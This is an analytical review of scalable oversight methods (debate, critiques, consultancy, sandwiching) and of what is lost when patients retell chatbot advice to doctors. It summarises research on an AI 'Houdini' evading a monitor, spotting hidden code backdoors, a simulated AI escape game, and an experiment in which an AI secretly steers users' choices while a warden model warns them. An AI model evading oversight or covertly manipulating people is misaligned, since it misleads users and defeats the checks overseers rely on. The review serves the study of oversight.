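Doctors are a more independent check on a model than a second model is, though not a fully independent one. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five models released in 2023 and early 2024. Two models agreed on a wrong diagnosis more often than a model and a doctor did. When a model missed the right diagnosis, individual doctors named it in 30% to 38% of those cases.

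That also means doctors missed it in 62% to 70% of those cases, compared with 49% of all cases. Some cases are hard for both doctors and chatbots, so a doctor is less likely to know the answer when the patient's chatbot has got it wrong. The worked model doesn't account for this, because it applies the same 80% rejection rate to every wrong condition.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that before hospitals adopt a model, they measure how often it and their doctors are wrong on the same cases. In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% that independent errors would produce. They know of no hospital that has published such figures. The audit would also need many cases. At these error rates, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass the proposed test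 in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

### What retelling can and cannot add

Information theory sets a limit on how much a retelling can convey. Suppose that three things form a chain, X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. The data-processing inequality then holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let X be what the model wrote, Y what the patient took from it, and Z what the patient tells the doctor. The doctor cannot learn more about the model's answer from the retelling than the patient took from it. In symbols, I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

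Suppose a model answers "urgent" or "not urgent" equally often, so that its answer contains one bit of information. If a daughter reports the answer correctly to her father 90% of the time, her report contains 0.53 bits of information about it. If the father then repeats her report to the doctor with the same reliability, the doctor hears the model's answer correctly 82% of the time, and only 0.32 bits remain. The doctor can't recover the rest by interpreting the father's words more carefully and would need another source, such as the original conversation.

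The inequality allows for no loss at all, as when a patient pastes in the whole answer. It also does not account for the reader's limited time. A doctor with six minutes may learn more from a good two-line summary than from several pages of chatbot text, even though the pages contain more information.

The larger limit is that the doctor wants to know about the illness, not the chatbot. If the patient's words depended on the illness only through the model's answer, the doctor could learn no more about the illness from the retelling than from the answer itself. But patients know things they never typed. One who says "it told me migraine, but the pain came on in a second" gives the doctor a fact that the model did not have. The most the doctor can learn is then what the answer and the patient's own knowledge reveal together, which can be much more than the answer alone. The Chinese dental patient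 who asked about irrigation added a fear of losing the tooth, which changed the treatment.

The British trial gives a rough idea of how well lay people use such knowledge to choose among a model's suggestions. The suggestions had a precision of 34.0% and the participants' answers 38.7%, so the participants multiplied the odds by about 1.2, compared with 4.5 for the assumed careful doctor. The improvement was this small even though they had read the full scenario, including details they left out of their messages. Real patients know more about their own symptoms. If a patient could multiply the odds by 2, the precision of the relayed conditions would be 51%, and after the careful doctor's check it would be 82% instead of 74%. But a patient's mistaken beliefs could also push the multiplier below 1.

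### Where an intermediary would enter a theory of oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate the chance that oversight succeeds from the abilities of the overseer and of the system it oversees. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard" and a usually stronger "Houdini" that tries to evade it. Both have Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess players, and the Guard wins with probability:

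p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. A player's rating in a given game depends on its general ability, but only within a range. Below that range the player is too weak to play at all, and above it more ability brings no benefit.

Engels and colleagues consider nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities. For a 400-point gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, they predict success rates of 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in spotting code with a hidden backdoor and 9.4% in a simulated AI escape called Wargames. The debate figure is close to the 50% that a judge would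 get by guessing. These estimates rest on curves fitted to models that are now old.

The formula has no term for a person who retells the Houdini's words to the Guard. The simplest way to add one would be to multiply by another factor. If half of retellings contained what the Guard needed and oversight failed in the rest, the 10.0% for backdoors would become 5.0%. This method would underestimate doctors, who can examine the patient and may reach the right answer without hearing what the chatbot wrote.

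A second option is to subtract points from the Guard's rating. Losing 100 points would lower its chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 36%. A user who adds useful knowledge about the case could raise the rating instead.

The data-processing inequality suggests a third possibility, that the retelling lowers the ceiling on the Guard's rating. A more capable expert can draw better conclusions from a retelling but cannot recover a warning that the user left out. Beyond some point, a better expert would then help less than showing the same expert the full answer. The ceiling would matter most where the expert has no other evidence, and less where they can test the claim directly, as curl's maintainers can by running code.

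Multiplying probabilities is also risky when the steps are related, and Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between steps could make errors worse or better. Nested oversight needs every step to succeed, so overlapping failures can help. Two steps that each work 90% of the time both work 81% of the time if their failures are unrelated, and 90% if the failures always coincide. A doctor and a second model are backups for each other, so overlapping failures hurt. If each misses 10% of errors, together they miss 1% of them when their misses are unrelated and 10% when the misses always coincide.

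One of the four games, Wargames, already has an intermediary. The AI and its monitor each send a list of planned actions to a narrator, played by another model, which combines them into a story and tells each side what happened from its point of view. In every game, the monitor learned the AI's moves only from the narrator's account, and the same model was the narrator, so the results cannot show how much was lost in the retelling.

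## Where do scalable oversight methods assume that the checker sees the AI's output directly?

In most scalable oversight methods, the checker reads what the model wrote, with no equivalent of the narrator in Wargames. The designers of the method decide what else the checker sees. The methods differ in who picks the material and what happens to the verdict.

| Method | What the checker reads | Who chose it | Where the verdict goes |
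| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Two answers and the arguments about them | Two AIs that each want to win | Into training, as the reward |
| Recursive reward modelling with AI-written critiques | The output and an assistant model's comments on it | The developer and the assistant model | Into the training of both models |
| Consultancy | One AI's case for an answer and its replies to questions | The AI, and the judge by asking | Usually into a research result |
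| Sandwiching | The result of a non-expert's work with a model | The researchers | Into an assessment of the oversight method |
| A relayed claim | The user's version of a reply | The user | Into the expert's own decision |

### Debate: two rivals choose what the judge sees

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two AIs each answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. In training, each AI tries only to win.

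Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One AI says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each AI has a reason to mention what the other leaves out, so the judge doesn't have to think of passports. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting.

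A judge can also settle a question that is far too large to check in full. Suppose an AI called Alice states how many primes there are below about a million. She must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent Bob says which. They repeat this with the half Bob picks, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge has to do only a little arithmetic and test that number.

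Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from complexity theory. If both AIs play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. They don't expect real systems to reach that limit.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to defeat all nine possible lies.

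The judge in a debate therefore doesn't need to see the whole output, but each statement must arrive unaltered, since a single misreported number in the prime example could lead the judge to blame the wrong AI. Irving and colleagues add that any part of a document or image an AI reveals must be genuine.

### Critiques: help with reading the output

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, builds on a common training technique. Developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve of, and use its predictions as the reward for another model. They then use models trained in this way to help people judge the next, more capable one, for example by writing critiques. An assistant model might write that a summary of a drug trial leaves out a side effect, and the person can then look for it in the original. People supervise the assistant in the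 same way as the main model.

The assistant directs the checker's attention, but the checker can still see the output. Early experiments suggest that this access matters. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews a 2022 study in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. By contrast, each judge in a 2020 experiment saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

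### Consultancy: one AI and one judge

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer and a weaker judge questions it. Zhang and colleagues trace the set-up to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used it as a baseline for debate. Of these methods, consultancy is the closest to asking a chatbot about a headache.

In the standard version of consultancy, researchers assign the AI the wrong answer half the time. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges were less accurate under these conditions than in debate. When people played the consultant, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Judges also agreed more often with stronger AI consultants, which made their verdicts less accurate.

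A real chatbot picks its own answer and is usually right, so a fairer comparison is "open consultancy", in which the AI argues for the answer it picks. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) said they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model. Their own two studies tested simpler kinds of help than a full debate and also found no overall advantage.

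### Sandwiching comes closest to the relayed case

Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021 and illustrated it with medical advice. In the example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate advice, without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. The name comes from the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The non-experts work with the model until they are convinced that they have succeeded, and the experts grade the result only after that. The researchers then revise the non-experts' method and repeat the process, hoping to find one reliable enough to use without experts.

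In a sandwiching experiment, a lay person works with the model and an expert judges the result, much as a patient might consult an AI and then a doctor. But the experts in the experiment know the full task and can examine the result itself, whereas a doctor may hear only the patient's retelling of what the AI said. The experts' grades are also used to measure how well the method works, and no patient's treatment depends on them.

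Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other tested understanding of a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. The researchers used answer keys in place of experts.

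| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person from each group who had done far better than the others without help. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which isn't possible when people supervise a model on a problem no one has solved.

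### Why the British participants did not beat the model

The British trial by Bean and colleagues had much the same structure, with lay people, a chatbot and an answer key written by doctors. But the chatbot users named relevant conditions less often than the control group, and far less often than the models did alone. Several differences between the experiments could explain this result.

One difference is the comparison group. Bowman and colleagues' participants had no web search when they worked alone, but the British control group could use whatever they liked. Recchia and colleagues' second study suggests that access to search matters a lot. Ten people who answered hard questions using only web searches scored 73%, about the same as people who could search and also saw an AI's answer (73% to 74%). The search-only group was small, and individual scores in it ranged from 50% to 90%. Access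 to search could explain why chatbot users didn't beat the British control group, but not why they did so much worse than the chatbot.

A second explanation is that the American participants combined their own knowledge with the model's. They could answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answer on the rest. A rough calculation shows how far this would take them. With four options per question, someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others scores:

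k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 57.2% gives a k of about 43%. If participants answered that 43% themselves and took the model's answer on the remaining 57%, where it was right 57.2% of the time, they would score 0.43 + (0.57 × 0.572), or about 76%, close to their actual score of 75.4% on the exam questions. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does as well on the questions they find hard as on the others. Even so, it shows that participants could have achieved their result without any skill at spotting the model's errors.

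For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, so the participants' checking probably did help there. Several asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the text.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found some support for this explanation. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a second dataset showed the same pattern. If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, we might expect longer conversations to end in right answers more often. But the pattern is only suggestive, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

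Their first study is stronger evidence. They gave 192 people two-option questions about law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban, topics most people knew little about. Participants scored 55% alone, barely above chance. They then questioned a chatbot, using tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants, and scored 71%. They would have scored 75% by accepting the chatbot's first answer every time.

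Low effort and poor pay don't seem to explain the British result. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, but Recchia and colleagues' second study paid people more than $800 to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions, and those participants didn't beat the AI's 75%. A lack of feedback doesn't seem to explain it either, since Bowman and colleagues' participants improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their assisted work.

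The British participants chose the next step from five options, and on that task too the chatbot users did no better than the control group. So the relative ease of multiple-choice questions is not a sufficient explanation either.

The British participants did have a harder time passing on information, because they had to decide which symptoms to describe. The American model automatically received the whole story, and the exam questions contained everything it needed. The British participants also received several possible conditions instead of one answer they could adopt. Bean and colleagues didn't penalise wrong conditions, so participants would have scored about twice as well if they had copied out every condition the model mentioned. Accepting the model's answer would have helped in both experiments, but it was easy only in the multiple-choice format.

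The models' ability also matters. In 2022 people and the model were about equally good at the exam questions, so each could correct the other. The models in the British trial nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full text, which left people little to add. Similarly, a review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that teams tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, and better than either alone when the people were better. If this pattern holds, the 2022 result is a poor guide to what lay users will achieve with today's models.

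No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The evidence best supports explaining the American result by shared knowledge and easy deference, and the British result by incomplete descriptions and difficult choices.

### Four assumptions about the checker

The methods in the table rely, to different degrees, on four assumptions: the checker receives the full output, no one selects what the checker sees, the checker has time, and the checker's verdict goes back into training.

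When the full output doesn't reach the expert, the expert also loses the chance to question the model. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants answered correctly in 72 conversations even though the model had got the question wrong beforehand. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer by asking in different ways. A doctor who hears "ChatGPT thinks it's a migraine" cannot question the model this way without access to the chatbot and to what the patient typed.

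Zhang and colleagues show how much a person can gain from questioning a model. They treat the exchange as an interactive proof, in which the model is a powerful but untrusted prover and the person is a weaker verifier who chooses the checks. The person accepts the claim once it has passed enough checks, and rejects it if it fails one or the rounds run out.

If each check lets a false claim through at most half the time, whatever the model replies and however the conversation has gone so far, five checks would let it through at most about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98% of rounds, a true claim would pass all five checks about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Ten checks would cut the risk of accepting a false claim to at most about 0.1%, but a true claim would then pass only about 82% of the time.

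These guarantees are hard to obtain in medicine because few diagnoses allow a check with a known success rate. Someone reviewing a conference timetable, by contrast, can pick entries at random and calculate the chance of catching a clash. The guarantees also require the verifier to choose the checks. If a patient has already decided which parts of the answer to mention, nothing limits the chance that a false claim will look sound. Zhang and colleagues tested a related procedure only with language models, so we don't know how reliably people would carry out the checks.

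The assumption that no one selects what reaches the checker is too strict even for debate, where the AIs select nearly everything the judge sees. A rival AI can protect the judge by exposing a misleading selection. Patients have no such rival when they choose what to tell a doctor, and nobody in the consulting room has both the knowledge and the motive to supply what they leave out. In the Sichuan experiment, a one-sided slant in a chatbot's advice passed through doctors without anyone needing to deceive the doctors.

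Seeing the full output doesn't remove the problem either. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, participants read an AI's complete argument before they searched the web. The search made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They may have counted each true detail they confirmed as support for the conclusion. Showing people arguments for both answers may help. In the first study, half of the participants saw the model's arguments for both answers, and they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong. However, their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and the researchers had not planned this analysis.

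The designers of these methods worry about how much time human judges need. Irving and colleagues suggest having people judge only some debates and training a reward model on their verdicts to judge the rest. Later theoretical versions of debate need only a few human judgements per question. Doctors have no such help when a patient brings a claim. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study spent about 20 minutes researching a question with two possible answers, while an entire visit at the Sichuan hospital lasted about nine minutes.

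### The expert's verdict doesn't return

In debate, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, so an AI that is caught misleading the judge learns to do it less. When a user relays an AI's claim to an expert, the expert's verdict usually isn't used to train the AI. Suppose the first participant in the headache example were a real patient who rated the migraine answer as helpful that evening. The next morning, a doctor suspects bleeding in the brain and sends the patient to hospital. The developer may receive the patient's rating but probably not the doctor's conclusion, which goes into the medical record.

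If the developer trains on such ratings, the model learns from the approval of the person who couldn't judge the answer. This would be close to open consultancy with lay people as the evaluators. In Roger's (2024) version of open consultancy, whose definition Recchia and colleagues quote, a model picks an answer and justifies it, an evaluator rates how likely the answer is to be right, and that rating becomes the model's reward. Researchers use open consultancy as a baseline that better oversight methods ought to beat.

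Lay users' approval may be a weak sign that an answer is right. The British participants chose among the models' suggestions only slightly better than chance. If users' ratings were no more accurate than those choices, training on them would reward correct answers only slightly more than wrong ones, and could reward a confident tone as much as correctness. Users also tend to rate an answer before they have seen a doctor or found out that it was wrong.

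A patient can return to the chatbot and type what the doctor said, but this second retelling can lose details in the same way as the first. People who never see a doctor have no judgment to report.

Developers could in principle recover some of these verdicts. Court rulings are public, and curl publishes many of its maintainers' decisions, though neither identifies the conversation that produced the claim. The Sichuan researchers linked chatbot logs to medical records, so connecting conversations to verdicts is technically possible in medicine. Developers would still need to interpret experts' verdicts carefully, because doctors sometimes reject correct claims or go along with requests they think are wrong.

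### Methods that start with the non-expert

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) consider users who can't fully say what they need or check what they get, such as someone who asks an AI to build a website. Their system breaks the request into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system then writes a detailed specification, which the researchers compare with a target document that the user never wrote down.

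With GPT-5, the specifications met 67% of the target requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they met 55%, compared with 36%. Nearly all the users were simulated, which is a serious weakness because simulated patients predicted real ones poorly in the British trial. One hired person tried the system on ten cases, and the scores again rose as the interaction went on.

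Zhou and colleagues also tested how much the system could learn from different kinds of feedback. They first used only the user's reactions, penalising questions the user didn't care about. This raised the average share of requirements met from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward based on the target document raised it to 55.9%. With GPT-5 in place of the models used in training, the figures were 61.6%, 62.9% and 65.9%. In both cases, adding the second reward more than tripled the gain.

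This is the most direct evidence here that a model does worse when it is trained only on the user's feedback, but it is weak evidence for medicine because another language model stood in for the expert and the differences are small. The simulated users were also better placed to judge the result than patients are, because people who want a website know best what they want, whereas patients often can't tell which symptoms matter or whether the diagnosis is right. Zhou and colleagues do not intend the system for safety-critical uses, where they think expert oversight is still necessary.

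### Does any of this matter if training happens in a laboratory?

A defender of these methods could object that they are meant for training, where the developer controls what the checker sees. The developer can hire doctors, show them the complete prompt and reply, and train the model on their verdicts. No lay user relays the output, so the losses in the British trial are not evidence that debate or AI-written critiques would fail.

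The assumption that the checker sees the AI's output directly is correct for training. It can fail after release, when a developer relies on users to take doubtful answers to an expert or to report bad ones. If a chatbot ends its reply with "see a doctor if this persists", its developer is relying on the doctor as a safeguard. But many users in KFF's poll never followed up with a professional, and some who did will not have mentioned the AI's answer. The safeguard is therefore weaker than it would appear in a test where doctors read the model's replies.

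Good training could reduce the problem without removing it. Irving and colleagues point out that a developer need not run debates after training, so a user would see only the answer. That answer might be honest but still rest on a description that left out the sudden onset of a headache. Two debaters working from the same description couldn't supply the missing fact, but they could say that it was missing, because Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an AI that admits ignorance and can justify it. A model trained this way might ask how quickly the pain began before suggesting a migraine.

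The reply to the objection therefore holds against relying on doctors to catch a released model's mistakes. It holds only partly for user feedback, because the harm from that feedback depends on how heavily developers rely on it and what other checks they use. It is not a reason to abandon debate or critiques as training methods.

The objection also assumes that developers use these methods. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The remark comes from a short review of related work, and labs may use methods they don't describe publicly. If the remark is right, the controlled channel that the objection relies on is still largely a plan, and relayed claims are not yet undermining any debate system in use.

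Even inside the labs, experts do not always read a model's output directly. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they argue that the volume could overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too difficult for them. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher describes having to ask one copy of a model to read another's output. In these cases the intermediary is an AI, and the researchers can still open the code if they have time, whereas a doctor can read a patient's conversation with a chatbot only if the patient shares it.

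## What can keep the user's retelling from weakening the check?

The simplest remedy is to send the doctor the whole conversation, so that the doctor can see what the patient typed and what the chatbot replied. Other remedies are to coach the patient, add a second reader such as another AI or a forum of fellow patients, or change which claims reach the doctor. They address different problems, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

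| Remedy | What it repairs | What it costs the expert | Best test so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send the conversation | Details lost in the retelling | Reading time | One clinic, 98 patients, no comparison group |
| Have a chatbot take the history and write a report | Details the patient doesn't think to mention | A short report to read | Randomised trial with 2,069 patients |
| Coach the patient before the visit | Poor choice of what to raise | Very little | Randomised trial with 802 adults, few of whom reported on a visit |
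| Add an AI that warns the user | Misplaced trust in the first AI | Nothing directly | Experiment with 120 people, none of it medical |
| Remove rewards or demand disclosure | Too many weak claims | Enforcement, and some good claims lost | Experience at one software project |
| Ask for a claim that carries its own test | The need to trust the user | Running the test | Everyday practice in software and mathematics |

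### Sending the doctor the conversation

Between April and November 2025, patients with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston first described their problem to AMIE, a medical chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini models. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 98 who finished the conversation and then saw a clinician. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in that journal on 8 October.

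AMIE is meant to fix two steps in the oversight chain. It asks follow-up questions where the patient's story has gaps, then summarizes what it has understood and invites corrections before suggesting any diagnosis. A patient with a headache therefore doesn't need to know that the speed of onset matters. After the conversation, staff emailed the clinician a summary and the full transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

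Clinicians completed surveys for 60 of the visits. For 16, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or the summary. Of the other 44, they found the material helpful in 33, and in 25 they thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. In interviews, clinicians compared AMIE's output to the work of a third-year medical student. They said they could spend the visit verifying a history instead of gathering one, whereas patients who had searched online on their own tended to bring scattered information that didn't fit their case.

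Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the changes in clinicians' behaviour were improvements. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases but put it first in only 55, so clinicians often received a list with a different diagnosis at the top. The doctors who supervised the conversations warned of anchoring. The figure of 88 may also be too high, because in 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which often came from a clinician who could have read AMIE's list beforehand.

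The Boston patients also had more protection than a transcript gives. A supervising doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen, then talked to the patient and corrected any errors. No supervisor had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, but patients completed only 100 conversations, so the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3% (with 95% confidence, using the 3/n rule for an event that never occurs in n independent cases).

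Supervisors sometimes corrected or added to what AMIE wrote. The preprint describes three such cases, including one in which AMIE mistook a past operation for an upcoming one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) gives the journal version's count as up to six. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that a doctor rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious. It also quotes Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, who objects that the study can't show how safe the chatbot would be without a doctor watching. A clinic that kept a doctor watching would need a second doctor for every patient, which would probably use more expert time than the transcript saved.

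Even without a supervisor, someone has to read the transcript. A doctor who reads 250 words a minute would need six minutes for a 1,500-word transcript, or two-thirds of an average visit at the Sichuan hospital. In the earlier queueing example, 40 extra seconds per case doubled the delay, and at that speed a doctor can read only about 170 words in 40 seconds. Some of the Boston clinicians found the transcripts inefficient because they arrived outside preparation time, so the clinicians had to review the same patient more than once. Brodeur and colleagues expect that linking the chatbot to the clinic's record system would help. This would fix the timing but wouldn't shorten the transcript.

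A summary is quicker to read than a transcript, but it can leave out details that matter. In *PCP-Bot* (2026), Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues tested a voice chatbot on simulated primary care cases. Clinicians rated longer summaries as more useful (a moderate correlation of 0.39), but they rated relevance lower when the patient had talked for longer (also moderate, at −0.39). A sensible compromise would be a short summary with the transcript attached, so that a doctor can check any line they doubt.

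Sending even more material may not help. Brodeur and colleagues did not give clinicians the model's internal reasoning, largely because it was too long to read before a visit. They also found that AMIE became more confident as a conversation went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right. A doctor who read the reasoning could become more certain without becoming more accurate.

This remedy is harder to apply to the chatbots people already use. The Boston patients knew that a doctor was watching and would probably have behaved differently in private, for example by pressing the chatbot with things they had read online. A private conversation may also include things the patient doesn't want in a medical record, and a patient who fears the doctor's reaction can still withhold it. The study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints, mainly spoke a language other than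 English or had only a phone, so its results may not apply to them.

### A short report in place of a transcript

The Chinese trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* had the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. It randomised 2,069 patients of 111 specialists to use a chatbot alone, use it with help from staff or go straight to the consultation. For patients who used the chatbot, the specialist received a report instead of a transcript, and consultations were more than a minute shorter. Help from staff made no difference, so most patients could evidently use the chatbot on their own.

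The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports that patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, which saved the specialist 76 seconds per patient. That would free about 50 minutes a day for a specialist who sees 40 patients. Patients also rated ease of communication with the specialist higher with the chatbot (3.99 out of 5) than without it (3.44).

Specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 with the chatbot and 1.73 without it. The second rating is low partly because the comparison group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Of the 72 doctors who found the chatbot useful, 56 named its history-taking as one of its most valuable features. A report with only the history might therefore bring much of the benefit with less risk of anchoring, but the trial didn't test one, since its reports also suggested diagnoses and tests.

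The trial's main outcomes were consultation time and ratings of communication and coordination, so they can't show whether specialists caught as many errors in three minutes as they would have in four and a half. Specialists may have caught just as many if the report had already covered the routine questions. But a fluent report could also make a specialist stop asking questions too soon.

When a chatbot deals directly with the clinic, the patient doesn't have to retell what it said, but the clinic still has to decide how much of the AI's work an expert will check. A pilot in Utah, which began on 5 October 2026, reduces the checking in stages. Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and other skin products. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the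 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

By the same 3/n rule, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%. Later checks would be much less sensitive. If one prescription in 100 were wrong and the doctor checked 20 a week (an invented number), only about 18% of weekly samples would contain an error. These figures also assume that the doctor recognises every error, but doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages often missed errors. The risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but sampling offers little protection to patients whose prescriptions aren't sampled.

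### Coaching the patient

Most patients will still describe their illness to the doctor themselves, so another approach is to help them do it well. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested this for Google with 802 American adults who wanted to prepare for an appointment. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and the others used a version of the same model instructed to ask about their situation, explain what to expect, suggest questions for the doctor and write a summary.

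Three primary care doctors, who did not know how the study worked, then rated 272 completed conversations. They judged the preparation comprehensive, meaning it scored at least four out of five on every step, in 67.2% of conversations with the special instructions and 50.6% of those without. The weakest step was gathering information about the patient, which the doctors rated as comprehensive in 74.6% of the specially instructed conversations. Google's researchers had kept this step short because they saw taking a full history as the clinician's job. A patient could therefore leave with good questions for the doctor without noticing that they had not mentioned an important symptom.

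Patients liked the coaching too. After the conversation, 73.8% of coached patients felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the ordinary chatbot, and 81.4% were confident they knew what to ask, compared with 67.1%. But patients' ratings were not significantly correlated with doctors' ratings of the same conversations, so a patient who feels well prepared may still have had a poor conversation.

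This is another reason for developers to be wary of training chatbots on users' ratings, though there may still be a weak connection. Tan and colleagues tested for correlations stronger than 0.30, and the doctors gave most conversations high marks, which left little variation to correlate.

The more important gap is that nobody asked the patients' doctors whether the visits went better. Two weeks later, 95 people returned follow-up surveys, but only 59 of them had seen a clinician. Of those 59, 33 of the 46 people with the special instructions (72%) said they had raised the topics they prepared, as did nine of the 13 with the ordinary chatbot (69%). There is no sign that coaching changed what patients told the doctor, though 13 people are too few to detect anything except a very large difference.

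Google randomised 5,960 people, of whom 1,656 tried a chatbot. About 42% of the conversations in the analysis ended before the preparation was complete, and the doctors rated only completed ones. Coaching adds almost no work for the expert, which is a good reason to study it further, but it depends on patients being willing to finish it.

Doctors can do some of this coaching themselves. A doctor who responds to patients' findings with interest could ask "What did you type?" or "Did it suggest anything else?" These questions take seconds and could bring up a symptom the patient forgot or an alternative they left out.

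### An AI between patient and doctor

CLEAR, an experimental messaging system, puts an AI between the patient and the clinician after the visit. The AI restates the doctor's instructions in plain language, helps the patient draft questions, and gives the clinician a short summary of what the patient is unsure about. Gong, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *In the Middle, Not on Top*, studied CLEAR with eight clinicians and 20 patients. It was meant for clinics where a doctor sees 40 to 80 patients a day for five to seven minutes each.

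Patients said it was less embarrassing to ask the AI a basic question than to ask a doctor, and clinicians said they needed less time to prepare. The study was small and relied on self-reports, so it can't show whether the summaries were accurate. Gong and colleagues warn that a clinic may treat a summary as the authoritative record even though it leaves out a doubt or a nuance. A doctor who reads only the summary is relying on the AI's retelling instead of the patient's. The patient's errors may become rarer, but the AI's may be harder to notice because they look like part of the record. Gong and colleagues recommend that such systems preserve uncertainty in the summary and let patients control what is shared.

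A second AI can also address the user instead of the expert. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested a "warden", a model that reads a person's conversation with another AI and privately warns the person if it detects manipulation. It can't block anything. The 120 participants made four decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, with help from an AI. In two of them, the AI secretly tried to steer participants towards a particular choice.

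| | Without a warden | With a warden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative AI got the decision it wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Participant made the right choice with an honest AI | Baseline | 8.6 points lower |

The warden was a weaker model than the one it monitored, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. But its false alarms made people doubt good advice. In the hiring task, for example, it tended to flag honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user.

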